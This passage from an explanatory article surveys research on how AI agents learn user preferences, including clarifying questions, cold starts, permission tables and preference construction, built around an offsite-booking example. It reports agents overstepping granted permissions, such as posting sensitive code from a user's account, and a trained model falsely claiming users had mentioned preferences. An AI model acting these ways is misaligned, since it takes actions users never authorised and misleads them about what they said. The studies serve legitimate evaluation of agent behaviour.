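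Tang and colleagues then used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and tested four models on all 43 tasks. When the models received every fact at the start, between 5% and 28% of their first plans were unworkable. When they had to ask, the figures were much higher:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Look-alikes learned before the first plan | Final plans that could not work |
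|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

The models learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

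Much of this is not visible in the final plans. Three of the models started with very different results but ended with similar ones, and GLM-5.3 Flash improved a good deal after rejections although it had asked almost nothing. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well a model asks by its first plan, which it makes before any feedback.

The test is harsh in that the operator refuses general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real manager would at least try to answer. But look-alikes make checking harder as well as asking, because an agent that can't tell which facts matter will struggle to decide what to put at the top of a plan. It can partly make up for this by changing one assumption at a time and planning again. If the offsite lasts two nights instead of one, the venue changes, so the number of nights belongs at the top. If the limit for the coach drops from $900 to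 $800 and the agent would still book the same coach, it can leave the limit out.

### Agreeing on what the agent may do

Even when the manager and the agent agree about the offsite, they can disagree about what the agent is allowed to do to arrange it. If she replies "yes" to "the farmhouse, 10 and 11 March, $5,400", she may think she has approved an idea, while the agent takes her reply as permission to pay.

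*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles from Meta, says that an agent should confirm a person's constraints as well as their goal whenever doubt could change the outcome, and should act only within the permissions the person has granted. Agents often exceed those permissions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), they did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

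The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases, in areas such as office work, travel, shopping and healthcare. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

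Agents went too far in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the job didn't show that an agent had behaved well. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague scope, an old instruction that no longer applied, and a tempting item next to the one the user had mentioned. The offsite has plenty of these pressures. For example, an agent with access to nine calendars might move a clashing meeting because that seems helpful.

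Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so 19.2% is not the rate for everyday use. They also counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other things the agents shouldn't have done.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, whereas a busy manager might approve one without reading it properly.

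The brief can record the permissions that the manager gives in advance. For example:

| | The agent may do this alone | The agent must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | Place free holds and pay refundable deposits of up to $500 | Make any other payment |
| Send | Write to venues about dates, prices and access | Write to the team, clients or the finance department |
| Change | Add provisional entries to the manager's own calendar | Move or cancel anybody's meetings |

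The agent should check these entries as carefully as the goal and with the same methods. "May I pay the $500 deposit today if it's refundable until 1 March?" is a better check than "Are you happy for me to go ahead?" because the manager can see exactly what she is allowing.

An agent may agree to a limit and later break it, as Yue found. When a limit matters, the company can build it into the agent's tools. For instance, it can give the agent a payment card capped at $500 and an email account that can send only to venues. The agent then can't exceed those limits even if it forgets them.

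### How much confirmation people want

An agent that ran all five checks on every decision would be very tiresome to work with, and people differ in how much checking they want. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 ways in which people's preferences about working with an agent can vary, with 31 settings in all. The three settings for confirmation are approving every action, approving a group of related actions at once, and letting the agent carry on without asking. Other settings cover whether the agent should raise its doubts together at the start or one at a time, and whether it should report an error before trying again.

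The researchers gave each simulated user one of these settings and told it to express the setting only through its behaviour, such as by growing impatient when an agent kept asking for approval. Four models then worked with these users, both with and without a sample of earlier conversations they could use to infer the preference. With the sample, the average score for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. The gain ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

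Language models simulated the users and scored the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people want each kind of confirmation, or whether they would have been happier. Five volunteers who rated a small sample of the conversations agreed moderately to strongly with the models' scores. The result still suggests that an agent can learn how often to check in from how a person has responded to earlier requests for approval.

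If the manager prefers to approve things in groups, the agent can put the number of nights, the guest list and the menu in one message. It should ask about a non-refundable deposit separately, so that she doesn't approve the payment by saying a quick "yes" to the menu. If she would rather hear nothing until the trip is booked, she needs to give the agent wider limits at the start, including permission to pay that deposit.

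## What can an agent do with a person it has never met?

Suppose the manager's first message to the agent is "Book an offsite for my team in March." The agent has no past bookings, conversations or approvals to learn from, so anything it does before she answers a question depends on its prior. Researchers call this a cold start. The term also applies when the agent knows a person well but nothing in their record is relevant to the new task.

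### How a film site dealt with new users

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles, encountered the cold-start problem decades ago. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past ratings resemble a user's and suggests what those people liked. This method cannot recommend a film nobody has rated yet, the case that Schein, Popescul and Pennock (2002) called the cold-start problem in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*. It also cannot make suggestions to a user who has not rated anything. In the same year, Rashid, Albert and colleagues, in *Getting to Know You*, studied which films MovieLens, a site run by the GroupLens research group, should ask new members to rate.

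A question is useful only if people answer it differently and the person being asked can answer it. Most people like vanilla ice cream, so asking a new user whether she does reveals little. Asking whether she liked Burkina Faso doesn't help much either, since she has probably never been there. Rashid and colleagues tried asking about the films whose ratings had the highest entropy, but this ignored whether people had seen them. In a pilot study, two people each looked through several hundred titles before they found ten they could rate.

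The researchers dropped that method and tried others on 351 new members, 49 of whom gave up before they finished signing up. Members who saw the most popular films first went through an average of 1.9 pages, each listing ten films, before they had rated ten films, compared with 4.0 pages for those who saw films chosen for both popularity and entropy.

A third method showed people films similar to ones they had already rated. People had seen many of these films, but in simulations with old ratings, ratings of 57 such films gave predictions only about as accurate as ratings of eight random films. Someone who rates one *Star Trek* film is shown more *Star Trek* films, and the extra ratings add little about the rest of her taste. Similarly, an agent that hears "farmhouse" and asks four follow-up questions about farmhouses would learn little about the person's other preferences.

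Personalising too early can also be worse than not personalising. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* describes a test of three common methods on people who had rated only a few films. On most measures, even the best method needed two or three ratings before it beat recommending the films with the highest average rating. Another needed at least 13 before its predictions were more accurate than the average rating. A new manager's first "no" to a venue is similarly weak evidence, and the agent should not rebuild its whole shortlist around it.

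### Why a known person can be new again

After a year, the agent may know a lot about the manager's taste in venues. If she then asks it to draft a letter turning down a colleague's request for leave, the agent can't tell from her liking for farmhouses how blunt the letter should be. Bose and colleagues point out that a cold start recurs whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier tasks did not reveal.

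A person's preferences can also change when the subject stays the same. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is having an emergency herself.

An agent can easily miss this kind of cold start when it has a long record of the person. One way to catch it is to check whether anything in the record would change what the agent is about to do. If the agent would write the same letter without the record, it should treat the manager as new.

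### Where a first guess can come from

The agent has four sources to draw on before she has answered anything.

**Safe defaults** are choices that do little harm if they are wrong. For the offsite, the agent could look for a step-free venue with free cancellation and keep to working hours. A safe default may differ from the most likely preference. Most teams of nine may not include a wheelchair user, but a team without one loses very little by meeting in a step-free venue.

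**The wording of the request** gives some clues. "My team" suggests that the sender manages people, and "offsite" makes a work event somewhat more likely than "party" would. But people who want different answers may type the same sentence. Bose and colleagues describe a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and a patient who wants simple steps, both asking how best to treat lower back pain.

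An agent can use data on other people to learn what managers usually choose and which preferences tend to go together. When nobody has collected such data, the agent can use a language model's general knowledge instead, since the model was trained on a great deal of text about how people weigh price against comfort or time.

### How one answer predicts another

Data on other people is most useful when it lets the agent draw several conclusions from one answer. Suppose past users fall into two types: planners, who like to settle the details themselves, and delegators, who would rather be told when the work is done. The agent gives a new manager a 0.6 probability of being a planner. It asks whether she would like to approve a shortlist of venues, and she says yes.

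| | Planner | Delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of wanting to approve a shortlist | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Product of the two | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Belief after "yes" | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Chance of wanting an itemised budget | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The last row allows a prediction about something the agent has not asked:

before: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60

after: 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.30 = 0.74

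If she had said no, the probability that she is a planner would have fallen to 0.16, and the prediction for the budget to 0.38.

At 0.74, the agent would be wrong about one time in four. That is good enough for adding a budget table to a draft, since she can delete it, but it would be a poor basis for anything hard to undo. The calculation also assumes that the two preferences are connected only through her type. If she asked for the shortlist because she doesn't trust a new agent yet, the agent can learn less about budgets from her answer.

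### When asking makes the answer fit worse

Without such data, a model has to choose its own questions and work out what the answers imply. Li and colleagues tested how well 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did this on ten existing sets of problems in maths, logic, science and social reasoning. The problems had correct answers, but each simulated user wanted the explanation in a particular style, such as one with little jargon or plenty of reassurance.

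The models answered once with no information about the user, once after asking up to five questions, and once with the user's full list of preferences. A language model rated how well each answer fitted the user, and the researchers converted the ratings to a score:

score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic answer) ÷ (fit with full list − fit of generic answer)

A score of 100 means that asking was as good as having the full list, and a negative score means that the answer fitted worse than a generic one. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%. Li and colleagues describe these as 29% of attempts, but each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of single conversations that went wrong could be quite different. Some of the negative scores were also very close to zero. The best score was only 40, which may matter more than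 how many scores were negative.

The models could ask up to five questions but asked about 1.5 on average, and those that asked more tended to score higher. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, raising it improved the fit in social problems and worsened it in maths and science.

Personalising also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss therefore appeared without any conversation, when the models only had to satisfy preferences while solving the problem. An agent focused on finding somewhere "not too corporate" could similarly overlook the date the quarter closes.

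These results concern the style of explanations, and newer models may do better, but they suggest that asking a question isn't always better than asking none.

### CAPE and the value of knowing what others want

Bose and colleagues designed CAPE, short for Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation, to learn from other users in advance which preferences go together. It works as follows:

1. From other users' complete lists of preferences, CAPE learns how each preference relates to the rest. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.
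2. For a new user, it starts from what people generally want for that kind of task.
3. It asks the user to rate one preference from 1 to 5, choosing the one that is most uncertain or has the highest expected information gain.
4. It uses the answer to update a short numerical description of the user, and with it the predictions for all the other preferences. This description is a latent user model, meaning that nobody observes it directly and CAPE has to infer it from the answers.
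5. After five questions, it passes the predicted preferences to a language model, which writes the reply.

Dividing users into planners and delegators, as above, is a latent user model with only two types. The best-performing version of CAPE used linear regression, a simple statistical method, with about 12,000 adjustable numbers. Its main rival was a language model with eight billion adjustable numbers. The researchers had trained that model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out questions and receives a reward based on how well the final reply suits the user.

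The researchers tested both on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems adapted from PrefDisco. The table gives averages over the four sets. As before, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with the full list of preferences scores 100.

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
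| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

CAPE beats the trained model by 12 points. It gains 7 of those points by starting with other users' average preferences, before it asks anything, and its five questions add about 5 more. A busy manager might find a good default nearly as welcome as a short interview.

CAPE's choice of questions also mattered little. Picking them at random reduced the fit by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, however, further questions improved the score very slowly, so CAPE's advantage came mainly from what it inferred from each answer. In the guessing games that Choudhury and colleagues tested, by contrast, the choice of question made a large difference. Choosing questions well probably helps less when style preferences tend to go together.

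The trained model hardly changed its questions in response to users' answers. On the maths problems, it asked every user the same questions in the same order. In one commonsense problem, one user wanted a casual tone and another wanted a formal one, but the model's second question to both was about academic citations. CAPE asked the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and found all three of each user's preferences.

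A further experiment shows how simulated users can hide a fault. Bose and colleagues trained another version with users who added a sentence or two to each answer. This version began to claim that users had said things they hadn't. It opened one conversation with "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference" and also told that user he had mentioned liking "auditory repetition". The simulated users went along with these claims, so nothing in training discouraged them. A real manager told that she had "mentioned" a love of the sea might object, or she might assume she had forgotten saying it.

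The larger doubt about CAPE itself is whether its results would hold for real people. Language models wrote the personalities and preferences of the users in PrefDisco, and CAPE learned from these invented users which preferences go together. Real people's preferences probably follow less regular patterns, so the 5-point gain and the high score for average preferences could both shrink.

### How long a language model's guess stays useful

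A company that has just launched an agent has no earlier users to learn from. In *Agentic-Priors* (October 2026), Arcanjo, Li and Stein tested whether a language model can supply the prior instead, using choices real people had made in seven studies of travel and shopping.

The weight that someone gives to travel time has no natural unit, so asking a model for it directly would be hopeless. The researchers instead asked for amounts of money where they could, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the model's estimate is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so each extra minute counts against a train half as much as each extra franc on the ticket. A program converts these amounts into a starting weight for each attribute, then adjusts the weights as the person makes real choices. For the manager, the model could estimate how much more she would pay for a venue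 without other guests.

The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of 100 people per study before it had seen any of them.

| Choice | No knowledge | Model told about the task | Model also told about the person | Fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Trips in London | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| New cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
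| New cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

When the model had details about the person, its guess was 5 to 40 points more accurate than a prior with no knowledge. The largest gains exaggerate how much the details helped, because in the two travel studies the prior with no knowledge did worse than picking at random.

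The advantage shrank quickly once people started choosing. In three of the seven studies, a single real choice closed the gap in accuracy. In three others, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the end, and in the seventh, of Chinese car buyers, the lead shrank to between 1 and 3 points. In the first three studies, the model's guess still helped somewhat on log-loss, a second score that rewards well-judged probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

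Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people a company would have to survey to do as well as the model. Matching its log-loss would take about 6 to 40 people, depending on the study, and matching its accuracy would take at most about six, except for beer, where it would take about 65. A company whose agent has already booked offsites for 50 managers should use those managers' choices, and keep the language model's guess for tasks nobody has given the agent before.

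But a manager who plans one offsite a year makes only one choice that matters, so a prior that helps mostly with the first decision could still be useful. The agent should not trust the model's confidence in that prior. When the researchers asked the model for a plausible range for each amount, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the program could learn properly from real choices.

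### Stereotypes and people who do not fit

Telling the model about the person improved its accuracy in only three of the seven studies. In the other four, the model did slightly worse, including in the credit card study, where the details were age, gender and income. Some of these differences may be chance, but the results weaken the usual defence of demographic guesses, that they are at least accurate. The details helped most in London, where they included whether the person had a driving licence and a car in the household, which directly affect how someone travels.

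Models also guess users' demographics when nobody has given them any details. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalisation" for when a model infers a user's background from the wording of a prompt and changes its answer to suit. The paper objects that this reduces people to "feature vectors", possibly without their knowledge. *DAIQ* (2025), which audits whether models guess demographics from neutral questions, describes the result as personalisation "driven by speculation rather than user intent".

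Telling a model to ignore demographics may not stop it from using them. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. It found a signal inside the models that correlated with the changes in their recommendations, by up to 0.87. Removing this signal often reduced a cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. Removing one kind of cue without disturbing others worked only for some models and attributes.

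An agent's developer can also run this kind of comparison. If the agent picks a spa hotel for a request signed "Margaret" and a go-kart track for the same request signed "Dave", it is stereotyping. One comparison isn't enough, because *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that the gaps between groups varied with the cue used to signal a group. Highly explicit cues also produced more bias than subtle ones.

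The manager's request to approve a shortlist is a better reason to guess that she is a planner. The guess could still be wrong, but it is based on something she chose to tell the agent about this task, and she can easily correct it.

Even a guess of that kind is less reliable if the person is unlike the population it was based on. Suppose the manager wants to approve the shortlist but refuses the itemised budget. Updating on both answers gives a 0.66 probability that she is a planner, which is close to the agent's starting estimate. She may be neither type, but the calculation can't show that because it only divides the probability between the two. When the answers point to different types, the agent should drop the types and ask about each important preference directly.

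The car studies suggest that a language model's general knowledge has a similar weakness. Buyers in the US and China answered the same survey, but the model's guess improved accuracy by 19 points in the US and only 7 in China. Measured by log-loss, the guess was worse in China than having no knowledge. Chinese buyers' choices were also harder to predict from other buyers' choices, so the model's limited knowledge of Chinese preferences may explain only part of the difference.

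### What the agent should remember

An agent that learns about people keeps information about them, some of which they never meant to give. Language models can infer a person's location, age, income and sex from ordinary text, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), and people who try to remove such clues from their messages tend not to fully succeed. Deleting the name of a city doesn't help much if the message still mentions a famous landmark. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes such inferences as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk, and notes that earlier work had not established when users find them acceptable.

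Another problem with the offsite is that the manager's colleague never agreed to let an agent store the most sensitive fact in the brief, which is that they use a wheelchair. The agent can avoid most of the risk by storing "every room must be step-free" instead, which is all it needs to choose a venue. It could also keep "likes to approve a shortlist" and discard any guess about the manager's age.

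Bose and colleagues recommend that systems let people correct inferred preferences and disclose when an answer depends on an inference. The agent could do this by keeping a short list of its inferences that the manager can open, edit and delete. The list would also help with stereotyping, since a guess that would be inappropriate to show her probably shouldn't affect her booking.

### A first session

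A first session should be short. MovieLens used to make new members rate 15 films, which usually took more than five minutes, so some people quit before they reached the home page. GroupLens' *Onboarding new users in recommender systems* describes replacing the ratings with a choice between groups of films, each shown with three examples and three descriptive tags. The new process took less than half as long. Users found their first recommendations more useful, although the predictions were slightly less accurate.

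The agent could apply this by showing the manager three kinds of offsite, such as a house the team has to itself, a hotel that arranges everything and a day out in the city. One choice then covers many smaller preferences. The evidence comes from real people, but they were choosing films, and a bad film suggestion does much less harm than a bad booking.

Microsoft's design guideline for cold starts recommends even fewer questions. It advises designers to ask people about their preferences only when other methods have failed, and then to ask for the minimum, make the session optional if possible, let people leave it unfinished, and store the answers with privacy in mind. This is professional advice rather than an experimental result, and it suits questions about taste better than questions about limits. The manager can skip a question about farmhouses, but the agent can't infer her budget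 from a prior. The agent should use its few questions to learn facts like that and leave most matters of taste to defaults.

After those questions, the agent should begin with work that she can undo, such as placing free holds on two venues. REVOIR's experiments support relying on easy corrections, but they involved only simulated users, who had nothing at stake.

The agent's permissions can then widen as it builds a record of correct predictions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should share in various situations, then had a system predict each person's decisions from their earlier ones and those of similar people.

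| What the system knew about the person's earlier decisions | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only the most confident quarter of predictions | 94.4% |

A short record helped a lot. With no record, the system did slightly worse than always sharing, which would have been right 69% of the time. Even with the full record, it would have shared about 15% of the items people wanted to withhold. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest involving the person in some decisions. An agent could handle the quarter of cases where it is most confident and ask about the rest.

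The results also suggest widening permissions one area at a time. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but tended to refuse when the data concerned finance, shopping or social matters. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time. An agent that has learned to choose venues for the manager should not get access to the company card on that basis alone.

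The study is a limited test of the advice. People made decisions about imagined situations, and the researchers counted only answers of "always share" or "never share", which leaves out the cases where people hesitated. They also tested predictions, not a scheme in which an agent gains permissions as its record grows.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant it more autonomy. This doesn't show whether the extra autonomy was deserved.

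If an agent's permissions depend on its record, that record should consist of predictions the agent wrote down before the manager answered. Her approvals are weaker evidence, since users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The record also has to be long, because a short run of correct predictions can be luck. An agent that is wrong 14% of the time will still get 20 in a row right about one time in twenty, and one that is wrong 5% of the time will get 60 in a row right about as often.

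Five correct predictions about venues might therefore justify letting the agent place free holds without asking, but they would not justify letting it pay a nonrefundable deposit.

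## What if the person does not yet know what they want?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the person has an answer to give. But the manager hasn't decided whether the offsite is for planning or for rest. If the agent presses her and she says "planning, I suppose", the agent becomes less uncertain, but it has learned almost nothing that will still be true next week.

### How a question can create its answer

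Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one, Slovic and a colleague offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents:

- The safer bet has an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot has a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

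Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% did so, and no single ranking of the two bets can explain both of their answers.

Slovic's explanation is that each kind of question draws attention to something different. A price is a sum of money, so people who set one start from the sum they could win. With non-cash prizes, such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Sceptical economists ran their own versions with stronger incentives, and the reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

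Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences "on the spot", especially when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Planning an offsite can be like this for a manager who does it once a year. She might choose the quieter of two houses but say she would pay more for the larger one. Neither answer is a mistake, but an agent that gets only one will treat it as a fixed preference.

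### Which preferences are already there

Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, thinks this picture goes too far. Simonson accepts that construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence shows something narrower: people struggle to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, Simonson also complains that researchers often sacrificed realism by using methods likely to produce the effect. The casino bets are open to that complaint, because two bets with the same average value give people little reason to prefer either. A rejoinder, *Preference construction and preference stability*, argues that constructed preferences can be stable. A person could, for instance, construct a preference once and then keep it.

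Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think which side is right depends on the person's experience. Someone buying a first pushchair may not know whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. A parent who has already owned a heavy one knows she wants a light one.

Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences settle using unpleasant noises, because nobody had chosen between them before. Their 84 students earned points for listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. Some students first read descriptions of the sounds, and others also heard them. The rest chose between two sounds and heard the one they picked. For some of these students one option was plainly better, while for others each choice involved a real trade-off. Preferences stabilised fastest in the students who faced trade-offs.

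An agent can therefore rely on direct questions when the person has made similar choices often and experienced the results, as when a frequent flyer chooses a seat or a programmer chooses a code style. When the task is rare and the options are hard to compare, as with a first logo, a personal essay or an unfamiliar medical treatment, the agent should expect the person to form preferences while choosing. One task can involve both kinds of preference, as with the manager, who knows her budget but has not worked out what the trip is for.

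The agent could also ask about the same thing in two ways, such as by having the person choose between options now and put a price on each later. If the answers conflict, it should treat neither as settled. This check follows from the reversal experiments, which didn't test it with agents.

### Requests that arrive before the goal

Assistants often treat a first request as if it came from the experienced parent. *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, an April 2026 position paper by Jo, De Simone and colleagues, uses the term "Fantasia interaction" for cases where a system commits to a concrete reading of a prompt that may be only an early sign of what the user wants. The name comes from the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

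People may prompt an assistant before they know what they want for three reasons. Working out a goal takes effort, while typing a request is easy and brings a quick result. People also don't know all the ways an assistant could help, so someone applying for a course might ask for a draft of a personal statement instead of help finding a story to tell. And much of what people want is hard for them to put into words. Assistants make the problem worse because their usual training rewards a single good answer. Their makers also present them as one text box, where each extra prompt feels free to a subscriber.

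Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of harm. In premature execution, the assistant finishes the work before the user has formed a goal, so she has to correct something she never properly asked for. In false satisfaction, the result feels helpful but works against her longer-term interests, as when someone who is burnt out gets productivity tips. In anchoring, the first draft limits the later ones. If the agent answers the manager's eight words with a full planning agenda, she may spend an hour rearranging the sessions without considering whether the team should have sessions at all.

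The paper proposes that an assistant should choose between four moves: showing other ways it could help, asking for missing information, helping the user form a goal, and doing the work. It draws on earlier research and selected examples, and does not measure how often these failures happen. False satisfaction is also hard to act on, because the assistant must judge whether a request conflicts with the user's own good. A student who asks for a solved problem set may have a good reason, and an assistant that questioned every such request would be tiresome and presumptuous.

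### Questions, examples and explanations

To help someone form a preference, an agent needs to do more than ask questions. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics between features that buyers can judge by looking, features they can judge only by trying the product, and features they can hardly judge without expert knowledge. The paper's model of a user, COPREF (for "co-constructed preferences"), adapts this distinction to conversation and matches each kind of feature to something the agent can do.

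| Kind of feature | What the person needs | What the agent should offer | Example from the offsite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to be asked | A question | The budget |
| Experience | To see real options | Examples | One long table or several small ones |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | An explanation | The terms for cancelling |

People can differ in which features they already have preferences about. For example, a manager who used to run a hotel could answer a question about cancellation terms at once.

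Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they requested, and 75% of the time after explanations. However, the researchers counted any written preference, even one made up on the spot, and the study doesn't show whether participants would have given the same answer a week later.

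CoShop, a test built on this model, has 100 simulated shoppers for each of three categories, clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of the features that make it the right choice. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so it has to find the item and also make sure the shopper can recognise it.

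| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Poor searching explains little of the stronger models' low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

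The transcripts show several reasons. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory. Their examples often repeated features the shopper already knew about. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said, and in 37% of conversations it stopped asking after two turns and started searching. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, used all five turns, showed the most examples and had the best average. When Saracay and colleagues replaced its item descriptions with complete ones, that average rose from 36% to 46%.

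The exact percentages depend on how a statistical rule sorted the features using purchase records, and some of its classifications are odd. It classed an author's name as something every reader needs explained, and waterproofing as something every shopper has to see examples of. The simulated shoppers also never forget a preference or change their minds. Newer models may well score higher, but the conversations still show a kind of failure that ordinary tests of clarifying questions miss, because those tests are designed for users who can answer.

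### Learning from possible results

Researchers who study designers have long argued that people come to understand a problem by looking at possible solutions. An architect might draw a staircase, see that it blocks the light, and realise how much the light matters. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) applies this view to language models. In its example, a user wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what that tone is. The first draft is too neutral, the next too intimate, and a third too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

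DiscoverLLM trains a model on simulated conversations of this kind:

1. A language model lists the requirements that a finished piece of work meets, such as a story, and arranges them from vague to specific. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".
2. A simulated user starts with only the vague requirements and can't state the others until it discovers them.
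3. The user discovers a requirement when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows something that meets it. Near misses count partly, since seeing the wrong pets also helps a person work out which one they want.
4. The assistant earns one point for each requirement the user discovers, and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

"What kind of pet?" earns nothing, because the user doesn't know yet. A story about a cat might earn a point.

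Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In creative writing, Qwen's discovery score was 39.0% when they only instructed it to help users discover their intent, and 45.2% after training. The trained model also wrote about a third less text. Training did not improve Llama's score in technical writing. Instructions alone lowered Llama's score in drawing tasks from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mainly asked questions that users could not answer. The best version of Qwen alternated between offering several options and refining one.

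The evidence from real people is more limited. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay with the trained Qwen or one of two untrained versions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Users of the trained model also tended to finish sooner. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, but others found its options overwhelming.

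An assistant that knows more about the user in advance may still need to explore what they want. In *When to Act, When to Wait*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that assistants missing 40% to 60% of a user's profile sometimes did better than assistants with all of it. They suggest that a full profile encourages unhelpful assumptions. Language models played all the users, so the result may not hold for real people.

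### Preferences that surface during the work

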